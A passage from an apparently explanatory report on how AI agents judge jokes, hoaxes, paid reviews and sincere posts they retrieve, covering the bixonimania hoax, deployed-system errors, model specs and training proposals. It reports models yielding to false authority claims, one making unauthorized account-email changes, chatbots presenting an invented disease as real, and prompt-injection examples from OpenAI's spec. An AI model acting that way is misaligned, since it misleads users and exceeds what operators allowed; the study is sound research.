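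A post that names a book could have a similar effect on an agent, though an agent with web search, unlike these models, can check whether the book exists.

Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to change an answer only if an argument or fact held up when rechecked. The table shows how often each model yielded to users who claimed expertise, before and after this instruction.

| Model | User wrong, before | User wrong, after | User right, before | User right, after |
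|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 7% | 1% | 61% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 11% | 99% | 38% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62% | 78% | 88% | 87% |

The instruction made GPT-6 Luna and Llama reject more corrections, including many valid ones. It made Ministral accept invalid corrections more often. The best result came from Llama when users cited textbooks. It accepted 70% of the invalid corrections, down from 96%, and still accepted 97% of the valid ones. However, the textbooks were real only when the user was right, so Llama may have recognized some of the titles.

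In a second study, the models worked as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven never broke this rule, including Llama, which had given up almost all its correct answers under pressure. The smallest Ministral made 58 unauthorized changes in 672 conversations, 45 of them after a claim of authority. A clear rule and a result from a trusted system seem to protect an agent better than its own judgment of who sounds right, but forum posts rarely come with such a rule or result.

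### Why a joker is different

All of these experiments involve speakers who want the listener to believe them, unlike a joker who expects readers to see through the joke. Sperber and colleagues separate understanding a message from accepting it. An agent can understand a paid mattress review but still has to decide whether to accept it. To understand the recipe for pizza with glue, it has to recognize that the author isn't offering advice.

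An agent that was good only at judging motives could trust a joker more than a salesperson. In the credit card example, a stranger with no bonus is more credible than one with a large bonus. Whoever wrote the glue comment was also unpaid and gained nothing if a reader bought glue. The rational model treats a recommendation as an attempt to get the listener to follow it, so it cannot represent a speaker who hopes that nobody will.

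Skill at recognizing jokes may not help with recognizing motives either. A paid review is usually meant literally, so a perfect sarcasm detector would classify it as sincere.

Studies of children suggest that the two skills can develop separately. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that children as young as three preferred information from a kind speaker to that from a malicious one. At about four, they began to recognize a lie when they knew the speaker meant to deceive them. But in the study that Mazzarella and Pouscoulous describe, children could not reliably distinguish irony from deception until about 13. The studies used different tasks, and language models may not learn these skills in the same order.

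Recognizing pranks and hoaxes takes some of both skills. Someone who recommends deleting a folder because it would be funny if a stranger did it wants that stranger to believe them. The rational model can represent this speaker as one who gains when the listener loses, much like Robinson and colleagues' misleading advisor. But the prankster may also expect the forum's regulars to get the joke. An agent that looks only for an ordinary incentive such as money won't find one, and it may not consider amusement as a motive unless it recognizes the joke.

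## Errors observed in deployed AI systems

In the experiments above, researchers chose the sources, the questions and the right answers. Public products answer whatever people ask using whatever a search finds, and outsiders usually see only the answer. The best-documented error of this kind involves bixonimania, an eye disease that a Swedish researcher invented in 2024 to test whether chatbots would present it as real.

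### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, teaches students where language models get their information. She explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted a clear example to show them. Her team made up bixonimania, a pink discoloration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts on Medium, where anyone can publish, and in two papers on Preprints.org, which hosts research before peer review.

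Chris Stokel-Walker reported the results in Nature in April 2026. The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026) gives dates for two of the chatbots' answers, which help show where the answers came from.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 16, 2024 | The first blog post appears on Medium |
| April 13, 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot calls bixonimania a rare disease |
| April 26, 2024 | Preprints.org posts the first paper |
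| April 27, 2024 | Perplexity, an AI search engine, states that one person in 90,000 has it |
| May 6, 2024 | Preprints.org posts the second paper |
| November 27, 2024 | The medical journal Cureus publishes a study that cites the second paper |
| March 30, 2026 | Cureus retracts the study |
| April 7, 2026 | Nature publishes its report |
| April 10, 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second paper |

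Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes Copilot calling the invented disease, bixonimania, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed the disease to too much blue light and advised seeing an eye specialist. ChatGPT told people whether their symptoms might mean they had it. The Smithsonian article relies on Nature's report for these answers, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

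### Disclaimers outside the abstract

Anyone who read either paper through would have learned that it was a hoax. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), lists four invented authors: Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. The lead author's full name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". The paper reports that a program detected the disease with 92% accuracy, then calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". It says four more times that the disease or its patients are fictional or made up, and labels one of its own references "(Fictional Reference)". The acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise.

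The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), presents a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". Its funding came from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, "for its work in advanced trickery".

The abstracts contain none of these admissions. The first gives a figure of one in 90,000 and mentions the prospect of better treatments, and the second concludes that blue light probably causes the disease. Many passages in the body read as just as sincere, including one claiming that most patients recover after wearing blue-light glasses for two weeks. A search system that returned only that passage would give an agent medical advice without any disclaimer, much as it can return a sarcastic comment without its "/s" tag.

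The abstracts contain less obvious clues. Both define blue light as having wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometers, which covers green to red. The second reports that people with "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z" suffered most, although the Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI. The disease's name is also odd because, as The Star points out, "mania" is a term from psychiatry. A sincere but careless author could make mistakes like these, so they are weaker evidence than an open admission. But they were good reason for a system to open the full text, which would have settled the matter.

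The systems erred on the first of the four questions about a post, which is whether it is an assertion at all. An agent could reasonably take the paper for a sincere report if it had read only the abstract, but not if it had also read the results section.

### Live search or training data

A chatbot could have found bixonimania by searching the web when someone asked about it, learned about the disease in training, or invented an answer when it met an unfamiliar name. The evidence suggests different explanations for different answers.

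Perplexity's answer almost certainly came from live search. The figure, one in 90,000, is in the first paper's abstract, which had gone online the day before. Nobody could have trained a new model on that text and released it within a day, and a model is very unlikely to have guessed the same number. The team may also have used the figure in earlier blog posts, but the oldest of those was only six weeks old, so live search would still be the likely explanation.

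Copilot's answer is harder to explain. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, writes that chatbots began discussing the disease within weeks of the papers' appearance, but Copilot called it a rare disease 13 days before the first paper was online. Copilot may have found the blog posts, which would mean it treated the disease as real without a source that looked like a scientific paper. But the sentence Smithsonian magazine quotes contains no fact about bixonimania that would require a source. A model may treat an invented disease as real just because the question mentions it, as models often did with invented details in the medical study described earlier.

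Gemini's mention of blue light matches the invented story, and nobody could infer it from the name alone. However, Smithsonian magazine reports that some of the questions put to the chatbots described eyelid discoloration due to blue light. If Gemini's question was one of these, the user had already named blue light as the cause.

When a chatbot names bixonimania to someone who has only described symptoms, it can't just be repeating a name the user supplied. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American how such a conversation went. The chatbot first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. When she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses, it listed other kinds of discoloration and eventually bixonimania. It is unclear where the chatbot got the name, and she gives no date for the conversation. By 2025, a new model could have learned the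 name in training, and a chatbot with web access could also have looked it up.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how training data works. She emphasizes Common Crawl, a nonprofit's huge archive of web pages that AI companies use to train models, but also mentions that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time. Training could explain the later answers, but not Perplexity's. Asking the same questions with web search off, and recording which pages each system fetched when it was on, would have helped to distinguish the effects of training from those of live search.

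The remedy depends on whether the claim came from a search or from training. An agent that finds the paper by searching can open the full text before it answers, and once the server withdraws the paper, later searches can find the notice. Withdrawing the paper doesn't change a model that already learned about the disease in training. That model may also have learned the claim from the abstract or someone else's summary, without connecting it to the disclaimer.

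### How the disease entered a medical journal

*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, November 2024) reported on 250 patients at an Indian hospital with dark circles around their eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM). Patients with more severe dark circles spent more time looking at screens. After discussing eye strain, the paper describes bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cites the second hoax paper. The reference list includes the hoax paper's full title, which contains the words "r-BS design".

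The disease didn't fit the study very well. Bixonimania supposedly turns eyelids pink, while Banchhor and colleagues recorded shades of brown, black and bluish gray in their patients. Smithsonian magazine takes the citation as a sign that the researchers hadn't read the paper. They may have seen only the abstract, or an AI tool may have suggested the reference, but the published accounts don't establish which.

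The Cureus study was a more dangerous source for an agent than the hoax because its authors were real, the journal was peer-reviewed, and the sentence about bixonimania came without a joke or disclaimer. The signs of a hoax were in the paper it cited. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made language models more likely to treat the disease as real, though nobody seems to have measured this effect. A system that counted the study as independent evidence would have been wrong, because the doctors had only repeated what the hoaxers wrote and had not diagnosed anyone with bixonimania.

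Cureus retracted the study 16 months after publishing it, when Nature asked about it. According to Tangermann, the notice mentions "three irrelevant references", one of them to a fictitious disease. The withdrawal notice for *Bixonimania* came 23 months after the paper was posted and gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason. An agent can check whether a paper has been retracted or withdrawn, but a check made before these notices appeared would have found nothing wrong.

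The AI system could instead have checked whether anyone else had written about the disease. If one person in 90,000 had bixonimania, there would be about 90,000 patients worldwide. Textbooks might not yet cover a new disease, but with that many patients, doctors unconnected to the original authors would probably have mentioned it somewhere.

### Satire, slang, a dangerous comment and a planted page

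Other public errors had different causes, and a system that avoided one of them could easily make another.

The Google AI Overview that recommended eating a small rock every day treated satire as a sincere claim. The satire was evident from the advice itself, though not from the page's address, because another site had republished The Onion's article. Searching for a sentence from the article would also have led to the original publisher. In this case, the system could have rejected the claim on its content alone, without recognizing that the author was joking.

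Slang caused a different kind of error in April 2024. Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, wrote a trending news item claiming that the basketball player Klay Thompson had vandalized houses in Sacramento with bricks. Thompson had just missed all ten of his shots in a game there, and in basketball a "brick" is a badly missed shot. Fans who wrote that he was throwing bricks were right, and most of them were sincere, but Grok interpreted the slang literally. Sorting the posts into sincere and sarcastic would not have corrected the error, but checking the game's statistics or searching for a police report would have.

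In October 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Reddit Answers had responded to a question about heroin and pain relief by quoting a user who credited the drug with saving their life. The comment appears to have been sincere and may have described the user's experience accurately. The problem was the user's competence to judge whether heroin is a safe way to treat pain. One person's experience can't establish that, and the replies exclude anyone who died after trying it. The subject of the question was a cue that the answer needed medical evidence, no matter who had written the comment. Reddit later stopped showing such answers alongside discussions of sensitive topics.

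In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested whether AI systems would repeat a deliberate falsehood. He published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating his claims, but Anthropic's Claude was not. The page was an insincere assertion that praised its own author, and no other source mentioned the championship.

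Germain also found that some answers included a note that the page might be a joke. After he added a statement that it was not satire, the systems seemed to take it more seriously for a while. An agent should give very little weight to such a statement, because a liar can add it as easily as an honest writer. An admission that a text is made up is much better evidence, since someone who wants readers to believe a claim has no reason to include one.

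Bixonimania, the rock advice and the hot dog ranking each concerned a subject on which almost nobody else had written, so a single page could dominate the search results. Google calls this a "data void". Search engines normally rank better pages above worse ones, but they can't do that when there is only one page. An agent in this position should tell the user that everything it found goes back to one source, or that it found no reliable answer.

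### What Google changed

Google explained the AI Overview errors in a blog post on May 30, 2024. It wrote that the Overviews had generally not made things up, as language models sometimes do, but had misinterpreted questions, misread the language of web pages or found little good information to work with. Google also announced more than a dozen technical changes. Four of them bear on posts:

- Its systems would get better at detecting nonsensical questions that should not receive an Overview.
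- Overviews would include less satire and humor.
- They would rely less on user posts where these could lead to misleading advice.
- Google would show fewer Overviews for kinds of questions on which they had not proved helpful.

These measures would probably have stopped both the rock and the glue answers. But the blog post doesn't explain how the software recognizes satire, which is hard when another site has republished the article. Limiting user posts is easier because software can identify a forum by its address, but it excludes sincere posts, such as the tenant's, along with jokes.

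Some later evidence bears on whether the changes worked, but none of it is a proper test. The news article that brought the glue advice back into an Overview was sincere and accurate, so a limit on satire and forum comments would not have excluded it. Germain's ranking was on a personal website, so a limit on forum posts might not have affected it either.

Xu and colleagues found that user posts made up a small share of the sources of AI Overviews in spring 2026, which is consistent with a policy of limiting such posts. However, their data include no Overviews from before May 2024, so they can't show that the policy lowered the share. The share also doesn't measure how often the system misreads the posts it still uses. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing how Overviews handled the same jokes and satire before and after the changes.

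### Why incidents don't give an error rate

A documented incident shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. Estimating the rate requires knowing how many similar questions the system answered correctly, which companies rarely publish. A product that gives 100 million answers a day and makes an absurd mistake in one of every million would still produce 100 absurd answers daily. That is enough for a steady stream of screenshots on social media, so a product that made the same mistake a thousand times as often might look no worse in the news.

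Google reported in its blog post that it had found content policy violations in fewer than one in seven million unique queries that produced an Overview. These policies cover harmful, obscene and similar material, so the figure does not measure how often Overviews are wrong or present a joke as fact.

People also share errors because they are funny, so the known incidents are unrepresentative. Anyone can tell that advice to put glue on pizza is wrong. If a chatbot repeats a plausible joke about printer settings, the user may try it, find that it doesn't work and never learn that the source was joking. Incident reports may therefore exaggerate how often systems give absurd advice and miss most of their ordinary mistakes.

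The answer also depends on how people ask. In the conversation Osmanovic Thunström described, bixonimania came up only after she had ruled out more common conditions and mentioned blue light. A patient who typed "my eyelids are pink" would probably have read about conjunctivitis first. Her experiment shows that the false disease could appear in an answer, but it gives little idea of how many patients saw such an answer.

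Incident databases have the same limits as the reports they collect. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, is dated April 9, 2026, two days after Nature's report and almost two years after Copilot's answer. Counting incidents by entry date would put this failure in the wrong year. According to the entry's summary, which is labeled as AI-generated, the chatbots misled users, but the accounts in Smithsonian magazine, Scientific American and Futurism identify no patient who was misled.

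Some reported incidents never happened. Google said in its blog post that people had circulated faked screenshots of AI Overviews, including ones about leaving dogs in cars and smoking during pregnancy. A screenshot is testimony about what a system produced, and the person who posts it may be joking, lying or passing on someone else's joke. Researchers who collect incidents have to check them, just as an agent should check a post.

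Even a genuine answer may be hard to reproduce. According to Tangermann, when Nature asked ChatGPT about bixonimania in March 2026, the chatbot answered that the name was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later it presented the disease as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had got better at giving safe and accurate medical information. That may be true on average, but neither answer is enough to confirm or refute it. If a system gets a question wrong one time in five, a person who asks once has an 80% chance of seeing the right answer. It would take 14 right answers in a row to make an error rate that high unlikely, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04.

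Now that the bixonimania hoax has been publicized, repeating the test is less informative. Searches for the disease now return articles about the hoax, and someone who asks a chatbot about it probably knows it is fake. A correct answer may show only that the system found the news coverage or that its maker fixed this one case. To learn whether the underlying weakness remains, a tester would have to invent another disease, which could mislead patients if the false pages spread. Osmanovic Thunström's team consulted physicians and patients to reduce that risk, but their papers still ended up in the medical literature.

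## Training models to infer what an author intended

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how they want their models to behave. Both documents cover text that a model fetches from the web, but they give more guidance on commands hidden in that text than on jokes or false claims.

### Obeying a post and believing it

An agent needs separate rules for whether to obey the instructions in a retrieved post and whether to believe its claims, and it should do neither automatically. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explicitly addresses instructions. It ranks their sources, with OpenAI's own rules at the top and developers and users below. Web pages and other tool results have no authority unless someone higher up grants it, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. This rule guards against *prompt injection*, in which someone plants commands in a page for a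 model to find. In one of OpenAI's examples, a web page tells visiting language models to include a certain link in their answers, and the model should leave it out.

An agent can treat retrieved posts as information rather than instructions and still act on a prank. Suppose a stranger, as a prank, posts "Delete the presets folder" for people whose photo editor keeps crashing. Without taking the post as a command, an agent may believe from it that deleting the folder stops the crashes, and then delete the folder for that reason.

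The two rules overlap in another of OpenAI's examples, in which a model must decide whether a comment promoting a cryptocurrency is spam. The comment's author assures any language model reading it that it is "definitely not spam". OpenAI lists this under malicious instructions, but it is a claim, and the model gets the right answer by disbelieving it. OpenAI also warns in the same document that a random web page "should not be trusted at all", but that passage is about whether to follow instructions found on the page. If it were a rule about belief, it would exclude the tenant's comment on deposits along with every other post.

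OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the ranking of instructions is fundamentally unchanged, but that the main risks now include manipulation by third parties. A new section, "Consider context carefully", comes closer to the second rule. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the section covers tool results, memories and files, and tells a model to weigh how useful such material is against the risk that it is outdated or that the model will misread it. This guidance could apply to the sarcastic suitcase review. In one example, an agent that automatically pays bills asks the user before paying if the bank details have changed, which amounts to checking a claim before acting on it.

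However, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the section as guidance on understanding people's intentions and preferences. These seem to be mainly users' intentions, not those of strangers whose posts turn up in a search. An earlier update, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This would help when a user asks how to treat bixonimania, but not when the user describes symptoms and the agent finds the disease by itself.

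Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contains a similar rule about instructions in documents and search results, and it goes a little further on which sources to believe. Claude may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be skeptical of unreliable websites. Anthropic mentions that it might write more detailed guidelines on how to weigh search results. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, any such guidelines would have to be consistent with the constitution, which has final authority over Claude's behavior. This approach is better suited to judging a website's reliability than an author's intent. The glue comment, for example, appeared in an ordinary thread about pizza, on a site with plenty of good cooking advice.

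Rules about actions offer some protection even when an agent believes the wrong post. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI wants models to prefer steps they can easily reverse and to make backups before taking any they can't. An agent following this would rename the presets folder instead of deleting it. Mowshowitz notes that users can now override the rule on side effects. He also criticizes many of the document's new examples for having obvious answers that don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A deadpan joke on a serious forum would be a difficult case.

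A written rule also doesn't give a model the skill to follow it. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Developers can try to teach the skill in several ways, and the table gives the closest test of each. None of these tests used real posts that an agent had retrieved to answer a question, so the methods are all still proposals for that purpose.

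| Route | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Keeping thread and forum data in the input | Programs labeled replies as sarcastic, with and without the previous post |
| Fine-tuning on posts labeled by their authors | Programs labeled tweets and comments |
| Training answers to follow credibility labels | Models answered questions from labeled passages |
| Learning from ordinary text which sources to rely on | Models learned invented names for famous people |
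| Reinforcement learning with search | Models answered questions by searching Wikipedia |

### Showing the model the thread

A model can't learn to use a clue that the software has removed. The first step is therefore to make sure each training example contains the forum's name and rules, the comment above the post, the replies, the date and any marker such as "/s". Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that the comment above a post helps a program detect sarcasm, but they didn't test whether it leads to better answers.

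Pairs of training examples that put the same words in different places would be especially useful, because a model can't get both right from the words alone. For example, the sentence about a second door in the basement could appear once on a home repair forum and once on r/nosleep.

Some training examples should have missing fields, because agents often retrieve fragments. In those cases, the correct output could be a request to open the thread. If every example had full context, the model might never learn that a missing forum name is a reason for doubt.

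Threads are long, so including them as context costs money and leaves room for fewer sources. The replies are also posts by strangers, and a prankster can use a second account to write "This is serious, it saved my laptop."

### Fine-tuning on what authors say they meant

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The simplest version would use posts that their authors had labeled as sarcastic or sincere, so that the model learned intended sarcasm rather than other readers' guesses. But an agent needs more than a label, so a better target for the suitcase review would be "The buyer thinks the suitcase is poor. A wheel broke at about the time they reached the airport." Oprea and Magdy's collection includes the tweeters' own plain-language versions, but only for 777 sarcastic tweets.

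In training, software adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the target text a low probability:

loss = −Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, post, thread), summed over the words *y*ₜ of the target

The post and its thread appear only after the conditioning bar, so the model is given them as input and is not trained to produce them. If the loss also counted the words of the post, a developer who fine-tuned on thousands of prank recipes might teach the model the recipes.

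A model's probabilities also need correcting when sarcasm is more or less common in its training data than on the forum being read. Training collections often contain equal numbers of sarcastic and sincere posts. Suppose a model trained on one of them gives a post a 0.8 probability of being sarcastic, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only 2% of posts on the forum are sarcastic, the software should multiply those odds by 0.02/0.98. The corrected probability is about 0.08, so the agent should read the post as sincere unless it has other evidence.

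Programs trained on one collection of posts may also fail on another, as Yi and colleagues found. A set of tweets contains few long reviews, technical threads or staged pranks, so a developer would need examples of those too. Authors can explain their own posts, but they have reasons to misreport some of them. For example, few people who post paid reviews will label them insincere.

### Training answers to follow credibility

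*Credibility-aware generation* attaches a credibility label to each retrieved passage and trains a model to take the labels into account. Pan, Cao and colleagues proposed it in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024). Their training examples paired labeled passages with a target answer and an explanation of how the labels affected that answer. In tests with irrelevant passages, outdated passages and misinformation, the model outperformed models that had the same kind of retrieval without this training.

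Training gives the model practice on thousands of cases where the credibility labels matter, which asking it to be careful does not. If a passage labeled high-credibility gives 1937 as the year a bridge opened and one labeled low-credibility gives 1952, the model learns to answer 1937. If the training set includes cases where only low-credibility passages are available, the model also learns to use them when it has nothing better.

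For posts, the hard part is choosing the labels. A single scale from low to high merges the questions of whether a post is an assertion, whether its author is sincere, and whether the author is competent. The glue recipe, a mistaken home cook and a paid mattress review might all get "low", but the agent should set aside the recipe, look for a better-informed source than the cook, and discount the review's praise. One label fits the suitcase review even less well, because the agent should give quite a lot of weight to its report of a broken wheel but none to its praise. A developer could instead label each claim separately for each of the three questions.

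A person or program also has to assign the labels while the agent is in use. If software assigns them by domain name, every comment on Reddit gets the same label. If a second model assigns them after reading the thread, its mistakes carry over to the answering model, which may rely on wrong labels more than it did before training.

### Learning which sources to rely on without labels

A model might also learn by itself which kinds of text to rely on. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with invented names for famous people. Their main experiment used a small open model called Pythia and facts about 4,000 people, and had four steps:

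1. They replaced most of the names with invented aliases and wrote statements linking aliases to people, such as one saying that "xyz" was Cleopatra.
2. Each statement started with one of two random strings of letters, which served as tags. They trained the model on these statements and on questions about the aliases. After the first tag, the statement always fitted the answers. If "xyz" was Cleopatra, then the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". After the second tag, the statement never fitted.
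3. They trained the model on new statements about other people, using both tags but no questions. Only the tags now indicated which statements to rely on.
4. They asked questions about the new aliases.

The model answered questions more accurately about aliases introduced with the reliable tag. During the first round of training, it had learned how much to rely on each kind of statement in the second, although nobody had designed the training method to produce this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect *implicit meta-learning*. It was larger in bigger models and when the tags matched the truth more consistently. In ordinary training text, signs that a passage comes from Wikipedia or 4chan, an anonymous message board, might act as tags.

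The effect was small, and it appeared only when the person's name came last in the statement. The researchers also asked directly for the name behind an alias, and the model did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they ran both rounds of training together.

The model also absorbed some of what followed the unreliable tag. In the first round, it did slightly worse on questions about aliases with a false statement than on those with no statement. So labeling a satirical article as false in a training set may reduce how much of it a model absorbs, but may not prevent it entirely. These tags were meaningless strings. A plain sentence such as "this entire paper is made up" might work better because a model has already learned what the words mean, but it might work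 worse if it is far from the claim, as the disclaimers in the bixonimania papers were.

The experiment is about what a model stores during training, while an agent reading a post has the text in front of it. So the finding is more relevant to what a chatbot "remembers" about an invented disease than to how an agent reads a thread it has just opened. But it suggests that a model already has habits about which kinds of text to rely on before it retrieves any posts, and that fine-tuning may change those habits in ways the developer didn't plan.

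### Rewarding correct answers from mixed sources

In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many answers, and training makes the ones that earned a high reward more likely. A search agent can learn this way when to open a thread, look for a second source or stop. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to search by rewarding correct final answers, and left the retrieved text out of the loss. But the models searched Wikipedia, which would have contained hardly any jokes, and training on such a collection does little to teach an agent to doubt whether a text is sincere.

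A developer could instead mix sincere reports, jokes, paid reviews and honest mistakes into the search results, then reward the agent for answering correctly. The penalty for a wrong answer determines how sure the agent must be before it answers, just as the possible loss determines how sure it must be before it acts. If a correct answer earns 1 and declining to answer earns 0, a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer teaches the agent to answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Without a penalty, the agent would learn to always guess, which is a bad habit for an agent that acts on posts.

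Another option is to have the agent state a probability *q* that a post's claim is true, and to pay it

1 − (*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if not. On average, this pays the most when *q* equals the real probability. For a claim that is true 66% of the time, stating 0.66 earns about 0.78, while stating complete certainty earns 0.66. The agent therefore has a reason to report its doubts, and other software can compare its estimate with the threshold for a particular action.

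Reinforcement learning needs questions whose answers the developer can check. Old technical threads are a good source if an official page later confirmed the fix. Facts about a particular landlord are much harder to check, but agents need posts most for facts like these. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model understood the post. It could reject the glue recipe because glue isn't food, and earn the full reward without learning to recognize jokes. To prevent this, a developer could also grade the model's account of what the author meant, at least on posts whose authors later explained their intent.

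Robinson and colleagues suspect that existing training may have made agents too trusting. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce the answers that people prefer. If people prefer answers that accept what they said, the model may learn to accept other speakers' claims too. Their experiments didn't test this explanation.

They also did not train any models. The harness and the warning described earlier work on a model as it is. When agents received bad advice, the warning added 28.3 percentage points on website navigation and 25 on shopping, but only 0.8 on choosing between code changes, where the harness added 22.5. Telling an agent to be suspicious may not help much when it has trouble judging the content.

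A developer could try to fine-tune a model on the harness's recorded decisions so that it makes the same ones without the extra steps. The model would also learn to reject good advice as often as the harness does. Even if this worked, the model would still need a separate test on posts.

### What a model might learn instead

Training rewards whatever works on the training examples, including shortcuts that fail elsewhere. One likely shortcut is to treat sarcasm as a sign of falsehood. Suppose a developer trains a model on passages like those of Reichman and colleagues, and 60% of the sarcastic ones contain altered facts. A model that rejects every sarcastic passage as false will be right 60% of the time, which is more often than if it accepted them all. But if the model is then used to read customer complaints, and 90% of the sarcastic ones describe truthfully what went wrong, it will wrongly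 reject that 90%.

The developer can remove this shortcut by altering facts in equal shares of the plain and sarcastic passages, so that tone doesn't predict which facts are wrong. The set also needs passages that combine sarcastic praise, which the model should reverse, with factual details that it should keep. Otherwise the model might learn to ignore tone and count "Superb suitcase" as sincere praise.

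A second shortcut is to distrust informal or non-native writing. If most of the reliable texts in a training set come from institutions and most of the unreliable ones from forums, style will predict the reward. The medical study by Omar and colleagues had roughly the opposite pattern, with false advice in formal notes. But a developer who collected only examples like those would risk teaching a model to distrust hospitals.

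Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a related problem when they made the tags imperfectly reliable. The model absorbed false statements that followed a usually right tag more than true statements that followed a usually wrong one. A model that treated casual spelling like the usually wrong tag could likewise discount a tenant's accurate report in favor of a well-written false one, doing that tenant the kind of injustice discussed earlier.

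One way to discourage this is to give the model two versions of the same report, such as "The deposit was refunded in full within nine days" and "got it all back in 9 days no hassle". Training can then add a penalty that grows with the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to them:

total loss = ordinary loss + μ(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two probabilities, and μ sets how much their difference counts. The penalty can teach a model to ignore useful evidence, because style sometimes indicates what an author intended. A sudden change to advertising language in the middle of a casual thread is suspicious, and a rewrite may add or remove signs of a joke. The penalty should therefore apply only to pairs in which the thread, the claim and the author's evident purpose stay the same. People who write in the relevant dialect or as second-language speakers can judge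 this better than a program that rewrites text.

The third likely failure is that the model learns to ignore any post that contradicts what it already believes. In Zeng and colleagues' test on political claims, every model scored higher without Reddit posts than with five of them. Reinforcement learning on those questions would probably teach a model to disregard the posts, since that would raise its reward. The model would then do well on questions whose answers it had learned in training, but badly when the answer had changed since, such as when an update moved a setting last week.

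To prevent this, some training questions should have answers that the model can't know or remembers incorrectly. Recent software changes are suitable because the official release notes show who was right. In some cases, one sincere user should be correct while the model's memory and several older posts are wrong. In others, the surprising post should be a prank, or the model will learn to favor surprising posts.

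The developer also has to avoid making the agent too skeptical. Kawada and Kellis found that models gave too little weight to their own earlier opinions, at least in arithmetic, so some training toward skepticism seems justified. But a single report should still change an agent's belief by about as much as the evidence warrants. An agent that ignored every surprising comment would be nearly right to ignore advice to put a laptop in the freezer, but it would also miss it when several people independently reported the same surprising fix.

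## Designing a test of how agents use posts

A developer who has trained an agent to handle posts needs to know whether the training worked. The test proposed here would place sincere, joking, fictional and paid posts among the sources for ordinary questions, then measure how much the agent relies on each. Nobody seems to have built this test, though researchers have built many of its parts.

### The same claim from different authors

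Suppose a user asks whether the cardstock setting will stop an Orlan P40 printer from jamming. The printer is invented, so the answer can't be in any model's training data. The agent's search returns the comment "Tell it the paper is cardstock. Never jams again." The test would present this claim in eight versions, combining each of four kinds of post with each of two possible facts about the printer.

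| Post | The setting works | The setting does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | An owner tries it, and it stops the jams | An owner tries it, and the jams stop for another reason |
| Joke | A forum regular mocks the printer and happens to be right | The regular makes the same joke and is wrong |
| Fiction | A character in a story about a haunted office tries it | The same story |
| Paid | Someone who has never used the printer takes a fee to recommend it | The same recommendation |

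An agent that ignores posts and answers from memory fails this test, because it treats the sincere owner and the joker alike. An agent that takes a joking tone as a sign of falsehood also fails, because half the jokes happen to be true. The joke gives no information about the setting, so the agent should answer as if it hadn't seen the post. To check this, the tester also asks the question with no post. If the agent recommends the setting less often after a joke than with no post, it has wrongly counted the joke as evidence against the setting.

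The sincere owner whose jams stopped by coincidence makes a false claim, but an agent that has only that comment is right to give the claim some weight. The tester should therefore score this part of the test by whether the agent distinguishes sincere posts from the others, not by whether its answer is correct. In a second version, where the agent can also find the printer's service manual, it should get the answer right.

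Earlier work has also used matched examples. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) recommends that experts edit test examples slightly so that the correct answer changes. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built questions in groups of four, such as whether to use a humidifier or a dehumidifier in a very dry or a dangerously wet room. All four questions require the same knowledge, so a model can't do well unless it takes the state of the room into account. In the proposed test, the intention of the post's author corresponds to the state of the room.

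Some pairs should use exactly the same words and differ only in the thread or forum around them. In the rest, authors should phrase the claim as they like, since people usually word jokes and sincere advice differently.

### Who writes and labels the posts

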